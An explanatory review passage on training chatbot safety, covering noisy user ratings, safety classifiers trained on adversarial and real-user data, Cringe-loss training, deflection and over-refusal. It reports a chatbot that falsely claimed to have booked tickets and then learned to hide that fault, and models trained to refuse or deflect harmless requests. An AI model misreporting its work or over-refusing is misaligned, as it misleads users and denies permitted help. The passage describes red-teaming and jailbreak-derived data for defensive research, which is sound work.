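Methods that rely on a user's past ratings also need users to leave enough of them. Han and colleagues observed one heart per 1,000 messages, and at that rate a typical user would have to receive about 10,000 replies to leave ten hearts. The developer must also link each person's ratings over time, which is harder on sites without accounts and reduces privacy.

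Newer methods try to use unreliable feedback instead of discarding it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a reward model while estimating how far to trust each rater. If *d* is the difference between the rewards for two options and *t* is the trust in a rater, the chance that the rater prefers the first option is

1 / (1 + e^(−*t* × *d*))

A positive *t* means the rater's choices usually agree with the reward model. If *t* is near zero, the choices have little influence. If *t* is negative, the method reverses the choices, so a rater who consistently lies still provides useful information.

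The method works only if reliable raters outnumber hostile ones. Changing the sign of every *t* and every *d* leaves their products the same, so the ratings fit equally well if honest raters are treated as liars and liars as honest. SafetyMix's even split between helpers and trolls would not provide the required majority. Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, not chatbots. In SafetyMix, the researchers also tried reversing suspicious labels one at a time. With ordinary trolls, reversal gave a 23% error, compared with 19% for removal.

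Other developers might filter by content, using an AI grader to discard conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. Williams and colleagues found that this often helped, but in most of their settings the grader rejected a large share of the training conversations. Filtering also taught one chatbot to hide its faults better. The chatbot had learned to falsely claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking system failed. With the grader in place, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

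Meta's researchers kept nearly all the feedback but limited its influence. Their reward model had learned to give proper refusals low scores, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward and a low weight for hearts. The low weight reduced the influence of honest and misleading ratings alike. At a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% rather than 28%, while the helpfulness score fell by 4% rather than 16%.

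Some methods give unusual raters less weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes one that estimates the most likely correct answer from several people's judgments, scores each person's reliability and adjusts the training accordingly. This reduces the effect of careless raters, but someone who recognises a harm that most others miss may also receive a low score. In DICES, for example, such a method could wrongly score the Latinx raters as unreliable because of a view they shared.

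## Training safety classifiers on each kind of data

Developers usually build a safety classifier by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on labels they trust. In 2020, Xu and colleagues took models trained on Reddit discussions and fine-tuned them on messages labelled safe or unsafe. One model had 256 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and the other had 622 million, but the extra size made little difference.

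Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023), in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, chose a model with only 66 million parameters, because a filter adds to the cost of every chat. They trained it in five steps:

1. Take a message and up to seven messages before it.
2. Mark each one "Human" or "Assistant" and join them into a single text.
3. Have the model estimate the probability that the last message is unsafe.
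4. Compare the estimate with the label and adjust the model to reduce the error.
5. Check the unsafe F1 on separate conversations during training, and stop when it no longer improves.

The last step keeps the model from simply memorising its training examples. For step 4, the researchers used a weighted loss, because unsafe messages are scarce in most datasets. If *p* is the estimated probability that a message is unsafe, the loss is

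−*w* × log(*p*) for an unsafe message, and −log(1 − *p*) for a safe one

With nine safe messages for each unsafe one, a weight *w* of 9 on the unsafe messages gives the two classes equal influence. If the model gives an unsafe message a 0.3 probability of being unsafe, the loss is 1.2 without the weight and 10.8 with it, so training adjusts the model much more to correct the mistake.

Kim and colleagues also tried showing the model four or six messages instead of eight. Going from four to eight raised the average unsafe F1 across seven tests from 71.6 to 77.1, but most of that rise came from a test made of single requests, which have no earlier messages. On BAD, the increase was only 1.5 points.

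A filter that checks both the user's messages and the bot's proposed replies has two chances to stop a bad exchange, but also more chances to interrupt a harmless one. The filter steps in when the estimated probability that a message is unsafe reaches a cutoff the developer sets. A lower cutoff catches more unsafe messages but interrupts more harmless conversations.

### What training on BAD achieved

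Xu and colleagues compared classifiers of the same size trained with and without BAD, the adversarial data they collected from recruited participants. The table gives F1 for the unsafe class on four tests. Two come from the *Build it Break it Fix it* collection, in which crowdworkers wrote offensive messages either freely or to fool a classifier.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Freely written messages | Messages meant to fool a classifier | BAD |
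|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets | 84.8 | 95.1 | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| Older datasets and BAD, single messages | 83.3 | 93.5 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Older datasets and BAD, with earlier messages | 83.3 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

Adding BAD to the training data raised the score on BAD's own test portion by 20 points and lowered the other three scores by 1.5 to 2 points. BAD's training and test portions came from the same pool of workers, the same bots and the same labelling rules, a close link that Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier may have learned much about unsafe chat in general, but it also learned how BlenderBot tended to fail in 2020, and this test can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

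The classifier in the middle row sees one message at a time, so it can't count turns, yet it gained almost 18 points. The turn-order shortcut discussed earlier can therefore explain little of the improvement, though the classifier could still have learned to recognise the bots' style.

Xu and colleagues conclude from the same row that the adversarial nature of the data mattered more than the added context. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because BAD differs from the older datasets both in being adversarial and in containing replies written by bots. To isolate the effect of the attacks, they would have needed ordinary conversations with the same bots, labelled in the same way.

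In a more practical test, the researchers used the classifiers as filters for a chatbot. They had the bot write the next reply in each of 180 adversarial conversations kept out of training, and asked three people to judge each reply. They also counted how often the filter changed the subject when crowdworkers chatted with the bot normally.

| Filter | Safe replies in adversarial chats | Replies that changed the subject in friendly chats |
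|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Trained on older datasets | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Older datasets and machine-labelled text | 83.9% | 0.3% |
| Older datasets and BAD | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| Older datasets and BAD, plus a sensitive-topic filter | 96.6% | 4.8% |

The second column alone would be a poor guide, because a bot that changed the subject every time would look perfectly safe. Training the filter on BAD improved safety while reducing interruptions. If interruptions were independent, the filter trained on older datasets would disrupt about 23% of friendly chats with ten bot replies, compared with 3% for the filter trained on BAD. This is probably because BAD's training portion contains about 42,000 messages labelled safe, including many ordinary chatbot replies, which the older datasets lacked.

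The rise from 87.2% to 94.4% is a difference of only 13 replies out of 180. With ten failures in that sample, the true failure rate on such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. The friendly chats were also with paid workers, so the 0.3% may not hold for people who bring their own problems to a chatbot.

### A filter tested on its own misses

For BlenderBot 3x, the 2023 successor to BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues retrained the public site's safety classifier, which had already learned from BAD, adding messages from the site that crowdworkers had labelled. These are the unsafe F1 scores of the two versions:

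| Test | Deployed classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 conversations | 51.42 | 98.44 |
| BAD | 80.48 | 80.49 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.96 | 84.36 |
| Freely written offensive messages | 93.64 | 93.84 |
| Messages meant to fool a classifier | 86.21 | 78.71 |

The first row appears to strongly favor organic data, and the researchers take it as evidence that training data must come from the same kind of conversation as the chatbot's actual use. But as they note beneath their results, the comparison is unfair to the deployed classifier because the logs contain only the unsafe replies it had missed.

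A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose a bot drafts 200 unsafe replies. The old classifier blocks 160, so 40 reach users and enter the logs. A developer then trains a new classifier that would catch 120 of the 160 blocked drafts and 30 of the 40 logged replies.

| | Caught among all 200 drafts | Caught among the 40 logged replies |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 160 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
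| New classifier | 150 (75%) | 30 (75%) |

In the logs, recall appears to rise from 0% to 75%, although the new classifier is slightly worse overall. A developer can avoid this selection effect by saving the blocked drafts and testing both classifiers on all of them.

The deployed BlenderBot 3 classifier scored 51 rather than zero, probably because the labelled data also includes users' messages. Those stayed in the logs even when the filter flagged them, so the classifier could still recognise some of them. Scoring users' messages and bot replies separately would show how much of the improvement comes from selection.

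The test set behind the F1 score of 98.44 probably contained a much larger share of unsafe messages than the site does, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the bot's replies on the site inappropriate. At that rate, a classifier with an F1 of 98 and similar precision and recall would wrongly flag only about one safe reply in 6,000, on a task where human raters often disagree.

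Safety was unaffected on three of the four standard public datasets, but the score on the fourth, which contains messages meant to fool a classifier, fell by 7.5 points. If precision and recall were equal in both versions, the new classifier would miss about 21 of every 100 such messages, compared with 14 before. Xu and colleagues write that safety on the public datasets was unaffected, and they don't explain the fall. The organic examples may have made the classifier less sensitive to subtle abuse, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. Training each version several times would help to show which.

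The BAD score barely changed, so thousands of labelled messages from the public site apparently did not help the classifier with the attacks that paid workers had used in 2020. The messages came from both standard and hostile conversations, and the researchers did not test the two groups separately, so it is unclear whether the hostile conversations alone would have helped.

### Older classifiers on real users' prompts

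*TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers on organic data that those classifiers had not screened. The data were 10,166 opening messages collected from a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. About 7% were toxic. The labels describe what users wrote, so the results don't directly measure how well the classifiers detect unsafe replies.

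Existing moderation tools did badly. Of the messages OpenAI's filter flagged, 84% were toxic, but it found only 12% of all the toxic messages. HateBERT, a model built to detect abuse on social media, found 77% of them, but only 6% of the messages it flagged were toxic. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a difference in style. People on social media state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and they can ask politely for something toxic.

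The researchers then trained the same small model on each of six older toxicity datasets. Its unsafe F1 on ToxicChat ranged from 0 to 51.6, and training on all six together gave 42.7. The model scored 72.1 after training on about 5,000 ToxicChat prompts. The model trained on all six older datasets caught 5% of the prompts written to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content, while the one trained on ToxicChat caught 84%.

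ConvAbuse, which also contains conversations between people and AI systems, did best among the older datasets, although its score varied widely between training runs. The experiment is good evidence that data from other settings transfers poorly to chatbot prompts, but it doesn't compare recruited adversarial data with organic data, because none of the six datasets is a collection of paid attacks on chatbots like BAD. The datasets also differed in size, and the winning model's training and test prompts came from the same site in the same two weeks.

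Lin and colleagues also gave the classifier Vicuna's reply along with the user's message, expecting a refusal or a toxic answer to be a useful clue. The score rose by only half a point.

### Removing one kind of data at a time

Researchers can also learn what each kind of data contributes through an ablation, in which they remove one part of the training data, retrain the classifier and see which scores fall. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) did this for an open safety classifier with about 87,000 training examples.

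The data the researchers call adversarial is synthetic, but its tactics come from organic conversations. The researchers searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for users' attempts to get around a chatbot's rules and had GPT-4 extract the tactics. A language model then combined two to seven tactics at a time to disguise other requests, both harmful and harmless. Recruited adversarial data is in the human-written portion, which includes prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming collection.

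| Data removed | Adversarial prompts, WildGuard's own test | Average of five public tests of prompts | Average of four public tests of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 86.1 | 82.4 |
| Machine-written adversarial prompts | 77.1 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| Machine-written direct requests | 85.7 | 83.6 | 81.3 |
| Real users' prompts | 84.6 | 83.9 | 81.9 |
| Human-written safety prompts | 84.5 | 84.8 | 76.4 |

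Removing the adversarial prompts from the training data lowered scores on adversarial tests by 8.4 points. As with BAD, the same process produced the training and test prompts, so part of the drop may reflect the particular way the researchers disguised requests.

Only 1,888 prompts, about 2% of the training data, came from real users. Removing them lowered scores on five public tests by an average of 2.2 points, or 11 points in total, and 10.3 of those points came from ToxicChat. Scores on the other four tests, which aren't samples of everyday chatbot traffic, hardly changed.

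The few real prompts helped a surprising amount, given that OpenAI's filter labelled them and had missed most of ToxicChat's toxic messages. But the filter's flags were usually correct, so most of the examples labelled harmful probably were. If 7% of prompts are toxic and a filter finds only 12% of those, about 94% of the unflagged prompts are still harmless. Labels from a weak filter can thus be accurate enough for training, as long as toxic prompts are rare.

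Some of the benefit may also come from training and testing on prompts from related sources. ToxicChat's prompts came from Vicuna's demo site, and the group behind Vicuna also collected LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the two sources of WildGuard's real prompts. A classifier trained on those prompts would have been trained on examples of what that site's visitors tend to write. A test on real prompts from an unrelated service would show how much of the 10-point benefit remains there.

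*EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this result. It presents a classifier for finance, medicine and law, where technical terms can hide harmful requests. For example, someone might ask how to conceal "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's value to allow for risk. Removing all 8,859 real users' prompts from the training data lowered the average score on six public tests of prompts from 85.7 to 84.1, and the score on the paper's own specialist test by only 0.1.

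The two results may be compatible. ExpGuard's fall of 1.6 points is an average over six tests, so it should be compared with WildGuard's average fall of 2.2 rather than its fall of 10.3 on ToxicChat alone. ExpGuard's total fall across the six tests is almost 10 points, and a large loss on ToxicChat could account for all of it. Separate scores for each test would show whether it does.

If ExpGuard really does depend less on real users' prompts, its other training data may be one reason. That data includes 27,887 human-written examples, nearly three times WildGuard's 9,491, and these may cover some of the same content as real users' prompts. Removing them lowered the average score on public prompts to 81.3, a bigger drop than removing the real users' prompts caused. But it also removed almost half of the training data, so the drop could be due to the amount of data removed as much as the kind.

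The score on the specialist test changed little because GPT-4o wrote the test's prompts from a list of technical terms. Removing the specialist training examples, which came from the same process, lowered that score by 8 points. Across these ablations, the score on a test tends to drop most when the training data most similar to it is removed.

A classifier that scores well on ToxicChat may have been trained on organic data even if the description of its training set doesn't make that obvious. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result yet on ToxicChat, for a classifier from the games company Roblox. The paper describes the classifier's 384,000 training examples as open-source and synthetic, but one of the open-source datasets is WildGuard's, which includes real users' prompts and attacks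 based on those users' tactics.

### Comparisons of equal size

None of these experiments compares a classifier trained on paid attacks with one trained on the same amount of organic data, with everything else equal. In chatbot safety, it isn't obvious what "the same amount" should mean. If both datasets had the same number of replies, the organic one would contain very few failures, and matching the number of failures would require labeling far more organic replies. For a developer with a fixed budget, the most useful comparison may be between datasets with the same total cost, including the cost of paying attackers or running a public website.

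Research on other language tasks has come closer to a fair test. The randomised experiment by Kaushik and colleagues compared adversarial and ordinary questions about short Wikipedia passages. Writers of the adversarial questions tried to fool BERT, an early language model, and earned a bonus for each success. The researchers then trained several models, including RoBERTa, on about 11,300 questions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right.

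| Training questions | Questions that fooled BERT | Ordinary questions | Questions from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |
| Random sample of attempts to fool BERT | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Ordinary | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |

Training only on successful attacks gave the best result on other successful attacks and the worst on everything else. Training on a random sample of attempts, including failures, kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the loss. This suggests that people who collect adversarial data should keep failed attacks. BAD keeps them because it contains whole conversations, while *Build it Break it Fix it* keeps an offensive message only if it got past the classifier. The finding may not apply directly to chatbots, because a model can still learn the correct answer to a question that fails to fool it, whereas a failed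 attack on a chatbot mainly supplies an example of a safe reply.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* adds evidence that the length of data collection matters. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Workers wrote statements under three conditions: with no model to beat, against a fixed model, and against a model updated after every round. Each condition ran for 20 rounds of 550 statements. After other workers checked the statements, 7,684 remained from the condition with no model and 6,911 from the one with the updated model.

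The researchers tested the models on about 1,000 statements written by experts who were not trying to fool a model. Despite having fewer examples, the model trained on attacks against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its lead after 20 rounds was therefore not limited to tests that contained adversarial examples. Attacks on the fixed model also produced better training data than ordinary writing, but attacks on the updated model produced the best, probably because workers had to keep finding new weaknesses.

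This result is encouraging for developers who can run repeated attacks, but it comes from just ten paragraphs, and the test statements were about those same paragraphs. Chatbot users can raise any subject, so 20 rounds might cover a much smaller share of what they do. *Build it Break it Fix it* ran for only three rounds on single messages, and in the 20-round experiment ordinary data still gave better results after three rounds.

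### Measuring false alarms on real traffic

A classifier can do well on all these tests and still interrupt too many harmless conversations. Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard as a filter for a chatbot that complied with 79.8% of harmful adversarial requests. The filter reduced that to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.4%. But the test included only 250 harmless requests, so 0.4% is a single refusal, and the true rate could be above 2%. All 250 were also disguised to look like attacks, so the test was hard but didn't represent what people normally ask.

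Real traffic supplies harmless messages in the right proportions, and a developer can learn a lot from it with little labelling. Suppose a share *b* of messages is unsafe, the classifier catches a share *r* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *a* of the safe ones. The share it flags overall is

*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *a*

When the share of unsafe messages, *b*, is tiny, the false-alarm rate, *a*, can't be much higher than the share of all messages flagged. If a classifier flags 5,000 of a million random messages, its false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.5%, and no one has to read the messages to know this. If people then check 500 of the flagged messages and find 400 harmless, there are about 4,000 false alarms in the million, or 0.4%.

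Anthropic trained the classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) on synthetic data and used outside attackers to find what the classifiers missed. It used real traffic to measure how many more requests the chatbot would refuse with the classifiers in place.

A filter that wrongly blocks few messages overall can still block a few users often. If 1% of messages concern biology and a filter wrongly blocks a fifth of them, it interrupts only 0.2% of all messages but could make the chatbot nearly unusable for a biology student. An average over all users would be of little use in a case like Anthropic's 2026 biology filter, which the company had to revise because it blocked too many harmless questions.

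*Clio* (2024), named after Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, describes a way to find subjects on which safety classifiers may be making mistakes. The researchers sorted a random sample of conversations with Claude into clusters of similar ones. For each cluster, they compared the share that the classifiers had flagged with an average "concern score" from a separate assessment. A cluster with many flags but a low score may contain false alarms, while one with few flags but a high score may contain harm that the classifiers missed.

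The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, so differences in concern scores account for about half (0.71²) of the variation in how often the classifiers flagged each cluster. The rest comes from errors in both the classifiers and the concern scores. Anthropic had found the scores highly reliable and treated them as correct for this purpose, but the comparison can't detect harms that both methods miss.

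Averages can also hide errors within a cluster. If five of 100 conversations are harmful and the classifiers flag five others, the flag rate matches the true rate even though every flag is wrong. Finding these errors requires comparing the two judgments for each conversation.

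## Training the chatbot itself

A filter can block a bad reply only after the chatbot has written it. To change what the chatbot writes, a developer has to train the chatbot too. The simplest method is imitation, in which the model reads a conversation up to some point and training raises the probability of the reply that came next. Chatbots learn most of their language this way, but they also learn bad habits. On Reddit, people often answer an insult with another insult, so a bot trained on Reddit learns to respond to abuse in the same way.

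Training a chatbot on friendly conversations can make it safer in friendly conversations without making it safer in adversarial ones. In 2020, Xu and colleagues took a model trained on Reddit and trained it further on friendly chats between crowdworkers. In friendly conversations, an automatic classifier then flagged 1.8% of its replies, down from 8.1%. In the 180 adversarial test conversations from BAD, however, people judged 55% of its replies safe, compared with 57% before the extra training. The friendly chats contained few hostile messages, so the bot had few examples of how to answer them.

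For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues tried training the bot to imitate organic conversations. They tested this on a version with three billion parameters because repeatedly training the full 175-billion-parameter model would have been far more expensive. The first score below is the share of the bot's new replies that the reward model classified as good. The second measures how many words those replies share with ones written by lab members, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every run from the third row down also includes the public datasets in the second row.

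| Added to the training data | Replies scored good | Overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All users' messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All the bot's own replies | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Replies that users rated, good and bad | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| All replies, labelled by a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Only the replies that the main reward model scored good | 90.3% | 16.6 |
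| All replies, labelled by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Training the bot to imitate users made it worse. Crowdworkers had judged a third of users' messages bad and a tenth inappropriate, so the bot was copying many poor examples. Even a good user message can be a poor example for a bot, because people come to a chatbot with questions and instructions and don't want the same in return. Training the bot on its own logged replies helped slightly, but it also reinforced the bot's failures.

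The large gains came from telling good replies from bad ones. They are probably smaller than they look, because the main reward model scored every run and also chose the training labels for the last three. A bot trained on those labels should score well on that reward model even if people would notice little difference. The overlap score, which doesn't have this problem, rose only from 16.5 to 17.8.

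### Lowering the probability of a bad reply

Imitation can use only good examples. To learn from the bad ones, Xu and colleagues used the Cringe loss, introduced in *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022). A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce, and this one works on tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. Before writing each token, the model scores every possible token, and a higher score means a higher probability.

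For each token in a bad reply, the method takes the model's *k* highest-scoring alternatives and picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. If *bad* is the score of the token in the bad reply and *alt* is the score of the alternative, the loss is

log(1 + e^(*bad* − *alt*))

Suppose a bot once agreed with a user that his neighbours "sound disgusting". After "sound", the model gives "disgusting" a score of 3 and "noisy" a score of 2. If the method picks "noisy" as the alternative, the loss is log(1 + e¹), or 1.31. Training reduces the loss by lowering the score for "disgusting" and raising the score for "noisy". Once the scores are 1 and 3, the loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13, and further training on this example changes little.

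Good replies keep the ordinary imitation loss, and the two are added with a weight α on the bad examples:

total loss = imitation loss + α × Cringe loss

An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of a bad token without choosing a replacement. Adolphs and colleagues compared it with Cringe training on toxic comments from Wikipedia. A classifier judged 59.4% of the original bot's replies safe, compared with 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after one round of Cringe training. Overlap with human replies in friendly chats did not fall, so the bot had not simply become bland.

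The method assumes that the model's likely alternatives are better than the token it is learning to avoid. If the most likely substitutes for an insult are other insults, training may just replace one insult with another. The method also assumes that labels are honest, and Adolphs and colleagues warn that trolls would supply false ones.

A trained bot makes new mistakes, which the old conversations don't contain. Adolphs and colleagues therefore repeat the process:

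1. Train the bot on the labelled replies.
2. Have it write new replies to the messages in the training conversations.
3. Label the new replies with a classifier or a reward model.
4. Add them to the training data and train again.

In the Wikipedia test, a second round raised the share of safe replies from 94.5% to 99.9%. The researchers used the same classifier to label the new replies and to score the result, but the method also did well when they repeated the test with Perspective, an unrelated toxicity detector. In the BlenderBot 3x tests, a second round raised the reward-model score from 90.4% to 94.5%.

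It is less clear how much the bad examples contributed. Xu and colleagues write that training on good replies alone helped less than training on both good and bad ones, but only the overlap score supports this. The reward-model scores were almost identical, at 90.3% and 90.4%.

### Baked-in safety

A bot's replies can improve a lot overall without becoming any safer. Crowdworkers judged 16.9% of BlenderBot 3's replies bad but only 1.1% inappropriate, so a reward model can give much higher scores just because the bot writes less nonsense. Xu and colleagues add that some of the replies labelled good may have been unsafe.

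Baked-in safety trains the chatbot on examples of what to say instead of an unsafe reply. In the original 2020 version, Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the training conversations. Wherever it flagged a reply or the message just before it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, such as a suggestion to talk about paddleboarding. They then trained the bot as usual, to imitate the replies in the edited conversations. The finished bot did not rely on a separate classifier, which someone who downloaded the bot could leave out.

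Xu and colleagues also tried the simpler method of deleting the flagged exchanges. They tested it on a small model, and after the usual training on friendly chats, a classifier still flagged 6.8% of its replies to Reddit messages. When they used the replacements instead and gave them enough weight, the figure was 0.2%. Deletion leaves a bot with no examples of declining to join in abuse, and these models often copied the language of the message they were answering.

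In the adversarial test conversations, baked-in safety raised the share of replies that people judged safe from 55.0% to 75.6%. With the same classifier used as a separate filter, the share was 87.2%. A filter checks each reply as it is written, whereas the bot has to generalise from its training examples to new messages.

The bot could also learn to change the subject too often. It never changed the subject in friendly chats with crowdworkers, but it did so 66% of the time when given messages from Reddit, even though filtering out flagged exchanges had removed only about 30% of the Reddit training data. Giving the replacements a third of the weight lowered the rate to 29%, but raised the share of the bot's replies that a classifier flagged from 0.9% to 3.3%.

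The wording of the safe reply also mattered. Crowdworkers who compared whole conversations liked the original bot about as much as one that changed the subject. They liked a bot less if it said it was not sure how to respond.

### Teaching the bot when not to deflect

For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues changed this recipe in three ways. They first had the chatbot deflect with one fixed reply, saying that the subject seemed sensitive and asking to talk about something else. They then varied the reply by inserting a name or topic from the user's message. Finally, they added the deflection to harmless conversations as an example of a bad reply and used the Cringe loss to discourage it there. The full method also used the Cringe loss on unsafe replies from the site's logs.

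The next table shows how each version did in conversations where the site's filter flagged no messages, and in the most hostile group, where it flagged at least 5% of messages.

| Training | Replies scored good | Safe, no flagged messages | Safe, most hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bot | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| General feedback | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| General feedback, and unsafe replies discouraged | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
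| General feedback and one fixed deflection | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| General feedback and varied deflections | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| The same, with deflection discouraged in harmless chats | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Full method | 88.8% | 100% | 99.8% |

Using the Cringe loss to discourage unsafe replies did little on its own, and the bot often became incoherent because it hadn't learned what to say instead on sensitive subjects. Training it to give one fixed deflection made it almost perfectly safe but nearly useless, because it deflected almost everything. Having the deflection name the topic solved most of this problem, and adding examples of when not to deflect solved the rest.

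All the safety scores come from the project's own retrained classifier, which had also picked out the unsafe replies used in training. A stock deflection easily passes such a classifier, so the 99.8% mainly shows that the bot deflected when the classifier would otherwise have marked its reply unsafe. No person rated these replies. The researchers also did not report how often each bot deflected in harmless chats, which the reward-model score indicates only indirectly.

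For the most hostile group, which scored 64.2%, the researchers chose points in the conversations where the reward model had rated the original reply bad, and they tested the bots without the filter that protected the public site. The score therefore does not mean that over a third of replies in hostile organic conversations were unsafe. Crowdworkers had put that figure at 2.4%. The apparent fall to 59.8% after general feedback training may be chance. All the published safety scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 replies per group. In that case, the fall would be 22 replies, and the difference between 99.6% and 99.8% would be one reply.

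For some users, a reply that changes the subject is harmful. If a chatbot told the man who said his family would be better off without him that this seemed to be a sensitive subject and asked to talk about something else, a classifier trained to find offensive language would probably not flag the reply. BlenderBot 3's site had a separate fixed message for users who mentioned harming themselves, but a bot downloaded without the site would not have that message.

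### The full-size model

Xu and colleagues then ran three rounds of Cringe training on the 175-billion-parameter model. They labelled replies with both the reward model and the new safety classifier, and dropped supposedly good examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. Crowdworkers rated the results on 213 organic conversations that had been safe up to that point.

| Model | Good replies | Inappropriate replies |
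|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% |
| BlenderBot 3x, one round | 88.7% | 1.3% |
| BlenderBot 3x, two rounds | 90.9% | 0.6% |
| BlenderBot 3x, three rounds | 94.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 30B, without the site's conversations | 72.3% | 0.6% |
| Llama 65B, without the site's conversations | 75.8% | 0.9% |

This is better evidence than the smaller tests because people judged the replies. It strongly suggests that conversation improved, but is only weak evidence that safety did. The paper does not give the number of replies rated, but if it was around 500, inappropriate replies fell from six or seven to two. The two versions of Llama, a different Meta language model, were not trained on data from the site's users and still produced fewer inappropriate replies than BlenderBot 3, so the starting model may matter as much as the organic data.

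The test also left out hostile conversations, which had seemed to account for most of the safety problem. The researchers do not mention using baked-in deflections in the large model, and the 99.8% and 94.4% figures come from different bots.

Users of the public site saw a similar improvement. Across 957 conversations, they liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's replies, compared with 2.12% for its predecessor, and flagged 0.07% as inappropriate, down from 0.15%. At the usual length of these conversations, that would be about a dozen flags in total.

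### Red-team comparisons and evasive answers

While Meta was labelling single replies good or bad, Anthropic was asking people to compare replies in pairs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the company turned such comparisons into training. A reward model learns to give each reply a score, so that the chance of people preferring the first of two replies is

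1 / (1 + e^(−*difference in scores*))

A reply that scores two points higher should win about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they red-teamed the model and chose the more harmful reply, as in the company's larger collection of attacks. For training on the second set, the researchers treated the less harmful reply as the better one.

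Each conversation continued from the reply the worker chose. Suppose a worker asks for help planning a bank robbery, and one reply sketches a plan while the other declines. If she picks the plan, the next pair of replies comes from a conversation in which the bot has already helped plan the robbery. As a result, the reward model is trained on many comparisons between a bad reply and a worse one, and on few examples of a bot handling a difficult conversation well from beginning to end.

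A flat refusal is rarely the more harmful of two replies, so it wins most of its comparisons. A chatbot trained on those scores can do well by refusing anything that resembles an attack, even if it gives no explanation or useful help. Bai and colleagues concluded that having workers choose the worse reply had been a good way to explore bad behaviour but was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. They thought this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply.

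The two sets of comparisons also conflicted. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, meaning it usually preferred the wrong reply. Training on both sets largely solved this, and larger models were less sensitive to the ratio between them.

About 42,000 of the roughly 44,000 red-team comparisons involved replies from the first model that Anthropic tried. The final batch of data, collected from much improved chatbots, contained no red-team comparisons. The reward model therefore had almost no human judgments about how the later chatbots behaved under attack. The judgments were also not very consistent, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons that included helpfulness ones.

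*Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's next method, replaced human judgments of harm with a model's. The model drafts a reply to a provocative request, criticises the draft against a written list of principles and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the chatbot on the rewrites, then has a model compare pairs of replies using similar principles and trains the reward model on its choices. People still compare replies for helpfulness. One aim was a chatbot that explains why it objects to a request instead of evading it.

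With the written principles, a developer could ask for explanations directly, which wasn't possible when workers only chose the worse reply. But AI labels can bring the old habit back. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment, AI graders often rated a reply safer just because it began with an apology.

### Harmless requests in the training mixture

Over-refusal can also come from the choice of requests, because safety training that uses only harmful requests doesn't teach a chatbot to tell them apart from harmless ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tested this with WildJailbreak, a set of training prompts classed as harmful or harmless and as plain or adversarial. Here "adversarial" describes a prompt's form, regardless of who wrote it. A harmless adversarial prompt looks like an attack but asks for nothing dangerous.

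The researchers trained models on different parts of the set:

- With harmful prompts only, a model refused harmful requests very well, both plain and adversarial, but also refused harmless ones.
- With plain prompts only, it did best on plain harmful requests and improved only slightly against attacks.
- With adversarial prompts only, it resisted attacks much better but did not improve much on plain harmful requests.

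Only the full mixture did well throughout. The second result is a reason not to rely on ordinary requests alone, and the third is a reason not to rely on attacks alone. A model that resists a disguised request but complies with the plain version may have learned to recognise the disguise.

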